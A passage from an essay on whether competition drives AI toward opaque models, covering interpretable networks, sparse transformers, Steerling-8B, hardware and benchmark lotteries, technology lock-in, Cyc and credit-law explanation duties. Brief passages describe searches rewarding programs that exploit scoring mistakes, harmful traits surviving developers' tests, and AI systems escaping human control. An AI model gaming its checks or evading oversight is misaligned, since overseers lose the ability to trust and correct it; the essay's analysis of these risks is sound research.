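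Rudin's mammogram network is restricted in a different way, by having to match parts of an image to earlier examples, called prototypes. She reported no loss of accuracy. According to the Quanta Magazine interview, her students adapted the method within a couple of months to critically ill patients' EEG scans, which record electrical activity in the brain. However, she said readable models are much harder to train, because their designers have to think about the reasoning process and make sure it is correct.

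Her account is evidence that the gap can be small for some medical images. But she developed the method, and the interview includes neither scores nor a test of whether doctors using the network catch more of its errors. Here "readable" means only that the network classifies images by comparing them with past cases, as a doctor might.

### Language models with most weights held at zero

For language, the clearest measurements of the loss in performance come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). The team trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

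A zero weight means no connection. In the small spam network, h1 combined all three traits of a message. If two of its three weights had been zero, it would have detected only one trait. Gao and colleagues hoped that a network with few connections could not easily spread one concept over many units.

To test whether this worked, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. When the team instead disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply,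 which showed that the model needed those parts for the task.

Gao and colleagues measured readability mainly by the number of connections in a circuit. They admit this is only a proxy, so they also studied three circuits by hand, which took one researcher roughly a day each. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One unit detected that a quotation mark was present, another recorded which kind it was, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the string.

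Another circuit computed how many square brackets were needed to close a list. It estimated how deeply the lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model omit a bracket. When they tested it, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure they had not yet seen is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size is.

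The evidence still has limits. The researchers who interpreted the circuits had also built the models, and they chose the three circuits because they looked simple. Even so, the units in the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

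Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The amount of computation a developer can afford would have to double seven to ten times before its sparse models could match today's ordinary ones, and competitors would use the same growth to improve their own models. Gao's team thinks that better methods could considerably reduce the extra computation, but that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

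The researchers also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in GPT-3. When they enlarged a network without adding nonzero weights, it became both more capable and more readable. But they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they accept that some of what capable models do may have no simple description. They mainly hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, not to replace them.

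### A language model that answers through concepts

The company Guide Labs claims to have made a language model readable while giving up much less performance. It announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026), after training the model's 8 billion weights on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

Steerling works somewhat like a concept bottleneck. A transformer processes the text, and just before the model chooses its next word, a special module rewrites its internal state as a sum of three parts. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), these are:

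- concepts that the developers labelled, such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine";
- concepts that the model found by itself during training;
- a remainder that neither kind of concept accounts for.

The labels come from an automated system that tagged the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Because the model's last step is linear, anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed to the choice of a word. If "olive" scores 5.0, for instance, "Mediterranean cuisine" might have contributed 3.2, an unlabelled concept 1.1 and the remainder 0.7. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

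Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven standard tests.

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |

Steerling beat two models that had used about twice as much computation, but a third model with a similar budget, LLaDA, scored ten points higher. These models also differ in their training data and design, so the table can't isolate the effect of readability on performance. Guide Labs ran a fairer test by training families of models with and without the concept module, at budgets that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. It reports that the models with the module were always slightly worse and that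 the gap did not grow with scale, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the gap.

If this result holds up, the largest developers would give up no more performance for readability, relative to their ordinary models, than small ones do. Guide Labs concludes that powerful AI may not have to be opaque. But results from an 8-billion-weight model can't confirm that. Most of the models in Guide Labs' comparison date from 2023 and 2024 and were far weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which it left out.

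Guide Labs says its models become easier for people to understand as they grow. It bases this on four automatic measures, including how accurately the model detects labelled concepts and how much of each prediction passes through concepts. Its announcement mentions no test in which people used the model's explanations to predict or correct its behaviour. A LessWrong post, also called *Steerling-8B*, raised the worry that training a model to match the labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

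The worry is partly mistaken, because each concept's contribution is part of the sum that determines the next word. But the label may be inaccurate, since a unit called "Mediterranean cuisine" could also carry information about something else. Wentworth warned of the same problem with the labels in causal models. The explanation also covers only the last step. It shows that "Mediterranean cuisine" made "olive" more likely, but not why the transformer activated that concept.

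This difference explains much of the gap between the two estimates for language. Gao and colleagues wanted people to be able to follow every connection that a task depends on, which required at least a hundredfold increase in computation. Guide Labs made only the final step readable and left an ordinary transformer underneath. For a model that is readable in the strict sense, meaning that a person can follow and check its own working, the thousandfold figure is closer to the relevant one.

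### When a small cost is still decisive

Readable models appear to give up almost no performance on very noisy tables such as the manhole records. Across tables in general, they give up a modest but measurable amount, and the best pretrained networks have widened the gap. Language models that people can follow connection by connection give up so much that no company could accept the loss and stay competitive. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Guide Labs has built a readable model as capable as the strongest of 2026, so neither has measured the loss at that level.

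Even a small loss of performance can matter a great deal under competition. Suppose a lender loses 100 million dollars a year to bad loans and could save 5% of that by replacing an additive model with boosted trees. It would gain 5 million dollars a year that a rival still using the additive model would not. By contrast, if a court that decides 500 bail cases a year used a readable model that was wrong 1.6 percentage points more often, it would make about eight more mistakes a year, which is less than its results would typically vary by chance. The court has no competitors, and it may well think that being able to check every decision is worth eight more mistakes. Selection pressure against readable models is therefore likely to be strongest where an organisation makes many decisions, can quickly see how they turn out, and loses business if a rival makes them slightly better.

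## Whether neural networks won on merit or through circumstance

Any comparison between readable and opaque models measures them as they are today, after years in which neural networks received most of the money, attention and suitable hardware. If history ran again with a few small changes, such as a different market for computer chips, the gap might be smaller or larger. A method has won on merit if it would win almost every rerun, and partly through circumstance if it would win only some.

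### Chips designed for video games

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which succeeded only after decades without suitable hardware and software. Backpropagation, which computes the slopes that gradient descent needs, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice. They had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but most of the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as promising.

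Hooker largely blames the processors of the time. An ordinary processor (CPU) can carry out almost any complicated instruction, but it handles instructions more or less one by one and fetches data through a narrow channel. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Graphics chips (GPUs), which engineers developed for video games and animation, can do many such simple operations at once. Researchers started using them to train networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

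Programs made of written rules usually gain less from a GPU than neural networks do. If one rule's result determines which rule applies next, the program has to wait for that result, however many calculations the chip could do in the meantime.

Circumstances had earlier favoured symbolic AI. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI research was symbolic, and its main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, handled logical expressions well but made neural networks awkward to write. Several specialised AI machines of the 1980s, including those of Japan's fifth-generation computer project, also suited logic programs better than networks. Symbolic AI lost its lead despite these advantages, so it is hard to explain the whole outcome by luck.

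The arrival of suitable chips may not have been pure luck either. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) explains that manufacturers turned to parallel processing when they could no longer shrink transistors without running into limits on power. If so, chips that do many simple calculations at once would probably have appeared in most reruns of history, even without video games, though perhaps some years later.

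Hooker's best evidence that the hardware lottery continues is the capsule network, which was designed to fix some weaknesses of standard image networks. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on chips built specially for neural networks. She admits that nobody can easily tell whether a rejected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks are also neural networks, and they are no easier to interpret than the standard ones. Much of the hardware lottery is between opaque methods like these, so different chips might well have made a different opaque method dominant.

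In one case, the chips do seem to work against readability. Hooker noted in 2020 that existing hardware couldn't take advantage of zeros scattered among a network's weights, although the first chips with some support for zeros were already on sale. Almost all the weights in the readable language models that Gao and colleagues trained are such zeros, so the chips may account for some of the extra computation these models need. But better chips would have to run them at least 100 times more efficiently before they could compete with ordinary models.

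### Tests that decide the winner

A method also has to do well on whatever tests researchers happen to use. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 language models using only some of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known test of language understanding. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks. Six different models came first depending on the choice, and nearly 60 of the 70 choices gave conflicting orders for the top three.

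Benchmarks usually average scores across tasks, which adds another element of chance because it penalises specialised models. A model that scores 95 on three tasks and 20 on a fourth averages about 76, and loses to a model that scores 77 on everything. Someone who only needs the first three tasks would be better off with the losing model. The winner then attracts more research and more careful tuning, so its lead on the benchmark grows. Dehghani and colleagues ask how far another type of model might have come with the same effort.

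All the models in the SuperGLUE comparison were neural networks, mostly transformers. The result shows that small choices can decide which network wins, but not that some other choice of tasks would have put a system of written rules first.

### When an early lead becomes permanent

Lucky events matter more if their effects grow. Chip makers design for neural networks because so many customers use them, and those chips give more people a reason to use neural networks. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, reports that Google's chip for neural networks performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on such work. He worries that specialised chips could narrow the range of workable algorithms too early. By Hooker's figures, a new chip typically cost 30 to 80 million dollars and took two to three years to develop, so few companies would design one for a method without customers.

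Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns. Using a simple model of it, W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to dislodge it.

In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Type R naturally prefers A, and type S prefers B. Both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. If nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs might be:

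```
            Technology A     Technology B
Type R      10 + nA           8 + nB
Type S       8 + nA          10 + nB
```

Suppose three people of each type arrive. If the three Rs come first, they all choose A. The first S then gets 8 + 3 = 11 from A but only 10 from B, so chooses A, and the other two Ss do the same. If the three Ss come first, all six people end up with B. If the types alternate, each technology gets three users. The result depends on the order in which the six people arrive, even though their tastes stay the same.

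*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a more gradual version in which each adoption adds only 0.1 to a technology's payoff. A lead of 20 adoptions exactly cancels a person's natural preference, and once a technology leads by 21, everyone chooses it from then on. If the two types of people are equally common and arrive in random order, one technology reaches that lead after 441 adoptions on average, and each wins half the time.

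The balance changes quickly if one type is more common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a gambler's winnings, which rise or fall by one with each arrival until they reach a limit. If a share p of the arrivals prefer A, and A starts with a lead of x (negative if it is behind), then:

```
r = (1 − p) / p
chance that A wins = (1 − r^(x + 21)) / (1 − r^42)
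```

When p is exactly one half, the chance is simply (x + 21) / 42.

| Share who prefer A | A's chance from an even start | A's chance if B starts 10 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 51% | 70% | 44% |
| 55% | 98.5% | 89% |
| 60% | 99.98% | 98.8% |

Luck and head starts matter a great deal when technologies are closely matched. But once 55% of people have a good reason to prefer technology A, it wins nearly every rerun, and usually wins even when it starts behind. So feedback alone doesn't show that neural networks won by accident. Someone who thinks they did also has to argue that the alternatives were nearly as good.

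Arthur described another case in which the worse technology always wins, and chance plays no part. Suppose each person gets 10 + 0.1 × nA from choosing A and 4 + 0.3 × nB from choosing B, where nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. Each adoption then makes A more valuable while B stays at 4, so nobody ever chooses B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had chosen it instead.

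The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can look ahead. If B's supplier knows how good B will become, the supplier can sell it below cost at first and profit later. Puffert replies that people often can't foresee how much a new technology will improve, and that the wrong one may become locked in when they can't.

Neural networks did poorly with little computation but improved rapidly with more, and a minority of researchers kept working on them through decades of weak results. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis, since some people bet on the method despite its poor start. But some readable method could be in the same position today, and we couldn't tell from its current scores whether it would improve as much with more computation.

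A technology's dominance is also weak evidence of its quality when adoption itself makes the technology more attractive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of petrol cars, which seem to have gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Later engineering studies suggested that steam might have been competitive if it had been developed equally.

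But people can just as easily overrate the technology that lost. The best-known supposed victim of lock-in is the Dvorak keyboard, which was meant to be much faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. There is even less evidence that symbolic AI would have matched neural networks at conversation or vision.

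### Several fields, one result

If neural networks won on merit, they should have won in more than one field. Researchers in speech recognition, computer vision and translation all switched to them within a few years of each other. Translation is especially informative because it changed methods twice.

The first change was from linguistic knowledge to statistics. In 2005 Google presented a system that broke sentences into phrases and chose translations using probabilities learned from text, eventually trillions of words. According to Saphra and colleagues, researchers spent years trying to improve such systems by adding grammar and meaning. These additions often helped when there was little data, and Google tested the promising ones on a large scale, but none of them lasted. When Google retired the system, it was still essentially a table for looking up phrases.

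Neural networks then replaced the table. In 2013 researchers revived a design from 1997 that GPUs had made practical, in which one network turns a sentence into numbers and a second turns those numbers into a translation. Within a few years neural systems dominated the annual translation competitions, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Neural systems succeeded even though critics had long suspected that BLEU, the standard automatic score for translations, favoured phrase-based systems.

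GPUs therefore influenced the choice between two methods that both learned from data. Statistical methods had already beaten written language rules on ordinary processors, in a trial conducted by a company that would have profited from a better translator. This is good evidence that learning beats written rules at translation, and it doesn't depend on the hardware lottery. The move to networks did make translation systems somewhat less readable, because a person could at least look up an entry in the phrase table.

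The agreement between fields is weaker evidence of merit if their choices had a shared cause. If three unrelated fields each had an even chance of choosing neural networks, the chance that all three would choose them is one in eight. If a single shared cause, such as cheap GPUs, determined all three choices, the chance would be one in two. Researchers in speech, vision and translation bought the same chips, read the same papers and borrowed each other's designs, so the true figure is probably closer to one in two.

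People who analyse tables could buy GPUs too, yet boosted trees remained the strongest method for most tables long after neural networks had become dominant in vision. Pretrained networks overtook boosted trees on TabArena only recently. Fast matrix multiplication evidently wasn't enough to make networks the best method everywhere. They outperformed other methods first on pixels, sound and text, as one would expect if their success depended largely on the task.

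### Forty years of Cyc

The longest test of the symbolic approach is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He wanted to use formal logic to write down common sense, the vast number of things that people know but rarely say. He expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading.

Cyc shows the appeal of a readable system. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version for finding insider trading. It flagged one possible case after an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier. Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. An investigator who doubted the result could examine that rule, and might point out that one of the two had always worked from home.

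The difficulty is that someone had to supply the rule. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* reports that the project took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over four decades to produce 30 million rules. That is about 60 rules per person per working day, at nearly seven dollars each. Liu finds no evidence that the project produced general intelligence.

Supporters of symbolic AI can't easily blame Cyc's hardware. Hooker reports that the performance of ordinary processors, which suit logical inference, rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. Cyc's developers had those faster processors, but the extra speed didn't help them much with writing the rules.

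They could more fairly blame Cyc's funding. Its $200 million over 40 years averages $5 million a year, whereas training GPT-3 once cost an estimated $12 million. Cyc was also a single, secretive project with one leader and one philosophy, and its developers never entered it in the public tests that would have allowed a comparison. Its failure is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand at anything like that scale, but weaker evidence against symbolic systems that learn their own rules, because Cyc mostly didn't learn its rules.

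### The evidence from brains

The animal brains that 1a3orn cited seem to offer independent support for neural networks, since they evolved without GPUs. But evolution could build brains only from cells, so they do not show whether anything other than connected units can produce intelligence.

Brains also aren't evidence for today's neural networks in particular. Hooker points out that a brain appears to learn through local changes to its connections, whereas training a network adjusts all its weights together. She adds that a brain needs far fewer labelled examples and runs 85 billion neurons on about as much power as an electric shaver. She concludes that other forms of intelligence may be possible with other hardware.

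The evidence suggests that most reruns of AI's history would end with learned, opaque systems for sight, speech and open-ended language, though at different dates and perhaps with different designs. The case is much weaker for tasks that people can already describe in rules, where symbolic methods never entirely disappeared.

### Neural networks that write symbols

People have brains but still invented written law, algebra and computer programs, because symbols are good for work that has to be exact and that somebody else has to check. Developers now combine symbols with neural networks for the same reasons. Stockfish, for example, uses a neural network but still searches for moves with code that people wrote. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Lenat argued before his death in 2023 that adding an engine like Cyc to large language models could make them more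 trustworthy and predictable.

In mathematics, developers combine a neural network with a proof checker such as Lean. The network suggests a step, and the checker accepts it only if it follows from the rules of logic. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, achieving a silver-medal score. But people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and a proof checker can't check whether a translation matches the original problem.

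Other systems search for programs. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in 2023, a language model receives some of the best programs found so far and writes a new one. A separate program runs and scores each new program, and the good ones go into later prompts. Like Stockfish's tests, this process selects by an explicit criterion, but what people keep at the end is readable code. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points someone can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. The largest known set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that produced one with 512. A computer can check this set by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of points, working out which third point would complete the line, and confirming that it is not in the set.

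A successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025. It can edit much longer programs, and one of its results concerned matrix multiplication itself. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers and still works when each entry is itself a matrix. Applied repeatedly to 1,024×1,024 matrices, it needs (48/49)^5, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's method requires. Real programs might not run any faster, since additions and moving data also take time. But the result is easy to verify, because the method relies on an algebraic identity with 4,096 coefficients and a short program can check every one.

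AlphaEvolve, an opaque system, also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind said the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The developers had considered using a neural network instead, but they preferred the rule because it performed better and because engineers could understand it, correct it and predict what it would do.

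The same system found a faster way to do a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. So readable code can also add to the feedback that Arthur described, by making opaque systems cheaper to train.

### Checking the product instead of the author

These examples weaken the claim that selection for performance always produces an opaque system. If a separate proof or program can do a job, developers can use an opaque network to find it and then use only the result, much as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. How the network found the program no longer matters much if the program is short and people can verify that it does what they want.

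The check is only as good as its criterion, though, because a search that rewards high scores will also reward a program that exploits a mistake in the scoring. An engineer may notice the exploit in a ten-line rule for assigning jobs, but is much less likely to find it in a large application. A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines of code an hour would need more than 33 hours to read ten thousand lines, which a language model can write in far less time. Having a second model review the code means trusting another opaque system. A proof checker avoids this, but only where someone has stated precisely what to prove.

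Many tasks don't produce anything separate from the network that people can check. AlphaEvolve's rule uses only a few facts about a job and a computer, so it fits on a page. A system that answers questions on any subject needs its knowledge each time it replies, and nobody has extracted that knowledge into a program people could read. Developers still have to run the network itself, and Byrnes's fact about tyres is somewhere in its weights.

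## Who sets the standard by which methods are selected

Google's engineers considered readability as well as performance when they chose AlphaEvolve's short rule over a neural network. Stockfish's tests measure only playing strength. Which methods are selected depends on the criteria people set, so anyone who thinks competition leads to opaque AI also has to explain why those people leave readability out.

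### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier calculation, opaque methods took over because researchers adopted them 10% faster than readable ones. Suppose that a law, a customer or an insurer now counts opacity against a method, so that opaque methods lose a share s of their fitness. Readable methods start to gain ground when:

```
1.1 × (1 − s) < 1,   so   s > 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 9.1%
```

If opaque methods already hold 90% of the field, the size of the penalty determines how quickly they lose it.

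| Penalty on opacity | Relative fitness of opaque methods | Rounds until their share falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | never |
| 5% | 1.045 | never |
| 10% | 0.99 | about 219 |
| 20% | 0.88 | about 17 |
| 30% | 0.77 | about 8 |

A 5% fitness penalty on opaque methods only slows their spread. A 10% penalty reverses it, but so slowly that few people would notice. If a regulator sets a 20% penalty but enforces it in only 40% of cases, the average penalty is 8%, and opaque methods keep spreading.

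The threshold also depends on the size of the advantage. If people adopt opaque methods only 1% faster, a penalty of just under 1% is enough. If they adopt them twice as fast, the penalty has to exceed 50%, and if 100 times as fast, it has to exceed 99%, which is close to a ban. A modest penalty could therefore change which models banks use for tables of loan data but have almost no effect on chatbots.

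### Breeders and their aims

People can penalize opacity only if they control which systems survive. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that people do. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. The conditions apply equally to a drought that kills the weakest plants and a breeder who decides which puppies to keep.

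They borrow from Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is far from the typical biological case. Companies copy ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones. Above all, people choose what to keep. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and AI systems meet that test because people build their successors, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-4 with GPT-5.

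Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Breeders made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, but they also bred others to fight. An army could likewise breed AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control over which ones it copied. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that systems that escaped human control and competed to reproduce would be very dangerous.

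The argument against Hendrycks's prediction that AI agents will become selfish has mixed implications for opacity. It supports the view that developers could refuse opaque methods, since they decide what to build next. But developers already had that control when neural networks became dominant, so having it doesn't ensure that they will use it to keep systems readable.

Opacity also makes selection by developers less reliable. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers with farmers who bred crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, and who occasionally found that a potato variety had turned poisonous. They quote Darwin's remark that people can select only on "external and visible characters". Similarly, a harmful trait that every developer would reject can survive many rounds of selection in a network if the developers' tests don't reveal it.

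Hendrycks could accept that developers are breeders and reply that competition sets their aims. He predicts that companies and governments will adopt the most effective AI agents they can to beat their rivals. A greyhound breeder may prefer calm dogs, but if customers pay only for speed, selecting for calmness will lose the breeder business.

Boudry and Friederich point to two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines publish their safety records and try to persuade passengers that they take safety seriously. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. They argue that competition in these industries need not erode safety if customers, regulators and courts penalise danger.

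The two sides are compatible on this point, because competition forces companies to meet a standard that people outside the companies can help set. The comparison is less encouraging for readability than for safety, since every passenger understands a crash, but few chatbot users know or care whether its developers can explain its answers. Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors, because it has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail.

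### What successful papers claim

Before customers or regulators see a method, researchers have already influenced whether it spreads. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every property that the paper presented as desirable.

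| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation (good performance on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Explains how the work meets a need in society | 15% |
| Discusses possible harm | 1% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Even efficiency was mostly a means to better performance. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued using few resources, while many presented it as a way to train larger models or use more data.

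Birhane and colleagues also object to how the papers define performance, which is nearly always as correctness averaged over all cases, with each case given equal weight. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have an unusual condition. A model that is wrong about only those 20 scores 98%. A model that is right about those 20 but wrong about 30 others scores 97%, so it ranks lower, even if the mistakes about the 20 are the fatal ones. The papers also use words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy, although a field could equally use them for safer systems.

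The study is good evidence of what researchers say they value, but weaker evidence that stating those values makes a paper succeed. Showing that would require comparing highly cited papers with ignored ones. If 96% of the ignored papers also emphasised performance, the emphasis couldn't explain which papers other researchers chose to build on. Reviewers may select for performance before publication, by rejecting papers that don't improve on previous results. Birhane and colleagues note that some reviewers require a new method to beat every existing system, and that authors write to win reviewers' approval.

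The people setting this criterion have also changed. Authors from companies appeared on 24% of the papers from 2008 and 2009 and on 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. For the largest technology firms, the share rose from 13% to 47%. More of the most influential research now comes from organisations that have to sell products, though this doesn't show that companies caused the emphasis on performance.

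### The pneumonia model that hospitals set aside

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project in the United States rejected its most accurate model because nobody could interpret it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits the case. The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home.

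On one dataset, a neural network achieved an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

The researchers also trained a system that learned written rules. It was less accurate than the network, but one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

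The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs and retraining. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

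They therefore accepted worse predictions to get a model they could correct. The difference was large on the first dataset, where the simpler model put a random pair of patients in the wrong order 23% of the time and the network 14%.

But these figures overstate what the patients would have lost. The test patients had received the usual care, so the asthma rule helped a model score well. Correcting the rule would probably have made a model safer to use but lowered its AUC. The score measured how well a model predicted deaths under existing treatment, whereas the hospitals needed to know who could safely go home. A reader with some medical knowledge could notice this difference even though the test could not reveal it.

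Caruana and colleagues later used another of the project's datasets, covering 14,199 patients, to train an additive model that included interactions between some pairs of variables. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The original network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the new model closed most of the gap, possibly nearly all of it. It also beat the two methods the team tried that combine many decision trees. However, the gap was small to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that a readable model could have matched the network on the first dataset, where the network had led by 0.09.

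The new model learned that asthma lowered risk, just as the old ones had. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the rule-based system had not revealed them. The researchers had been right to worry about undetected problems. If doctors recognise a pattern as suspicious, they can now remove it by redrawing one graph.

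### Reasons for refusing credit

The pneumonia researchers set their own criterion, but for American lenders the law sets part of it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give reasons when it refuses an application. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) explains that the reasons must be specific, state the main grounds for the refusal, and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

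According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for these rules, said in 2022 that they prohibit lenders from using complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents. Its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute what the documents said.

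The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it still applies after the withdrawal of the 2022 guidance. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the main changes, which concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, but not the duty to explain refusals. As of October 2026, lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the guidance on what this means for complex algorithms.

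An additive model makes it fairly easy to meet the duty to give the main reasons for a refusal. If missed payments take 1.2 points off an applicant's score, high debt takes off 0.8 and a long-standing account adds 0.3, the main reasons are the missed payments and the debt. A model that combines variables can be harder to explain. Suppose it refuses only applicants who have both high debt and a new account. Changing either would reverse the decision, so neither is the main reason on its own. The lender can describe one such combination accurately, but boosted trees may contain hundreds of overlapping combinations.

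The law makes opaque models more expensive to use but doesn't require readable ones, and a lender may believe it can extract accurate reasons from an opaque model. The lender in the earlier example could save 5 million dollars a year by switching from an additive model to boosted trees. If producing and defending explanations for the boosted trees costs more than that, the additive model is the better business choice. The lender bears most of the cost of readability because its predictions are slightly worse, although borrowers may also face higher interest rates or mistaken refusals.

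Colorado will add different duties on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that an AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. These duties could help someone whose income the bank had recorded wrongly. But a bank can show a customer the inputs to an opaque model without knowing how the model combined them, so a duty to show the data puts opaque models at much less of a disadvantage than a duty to give accurate reasons does.

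### Approval before use in aircraft

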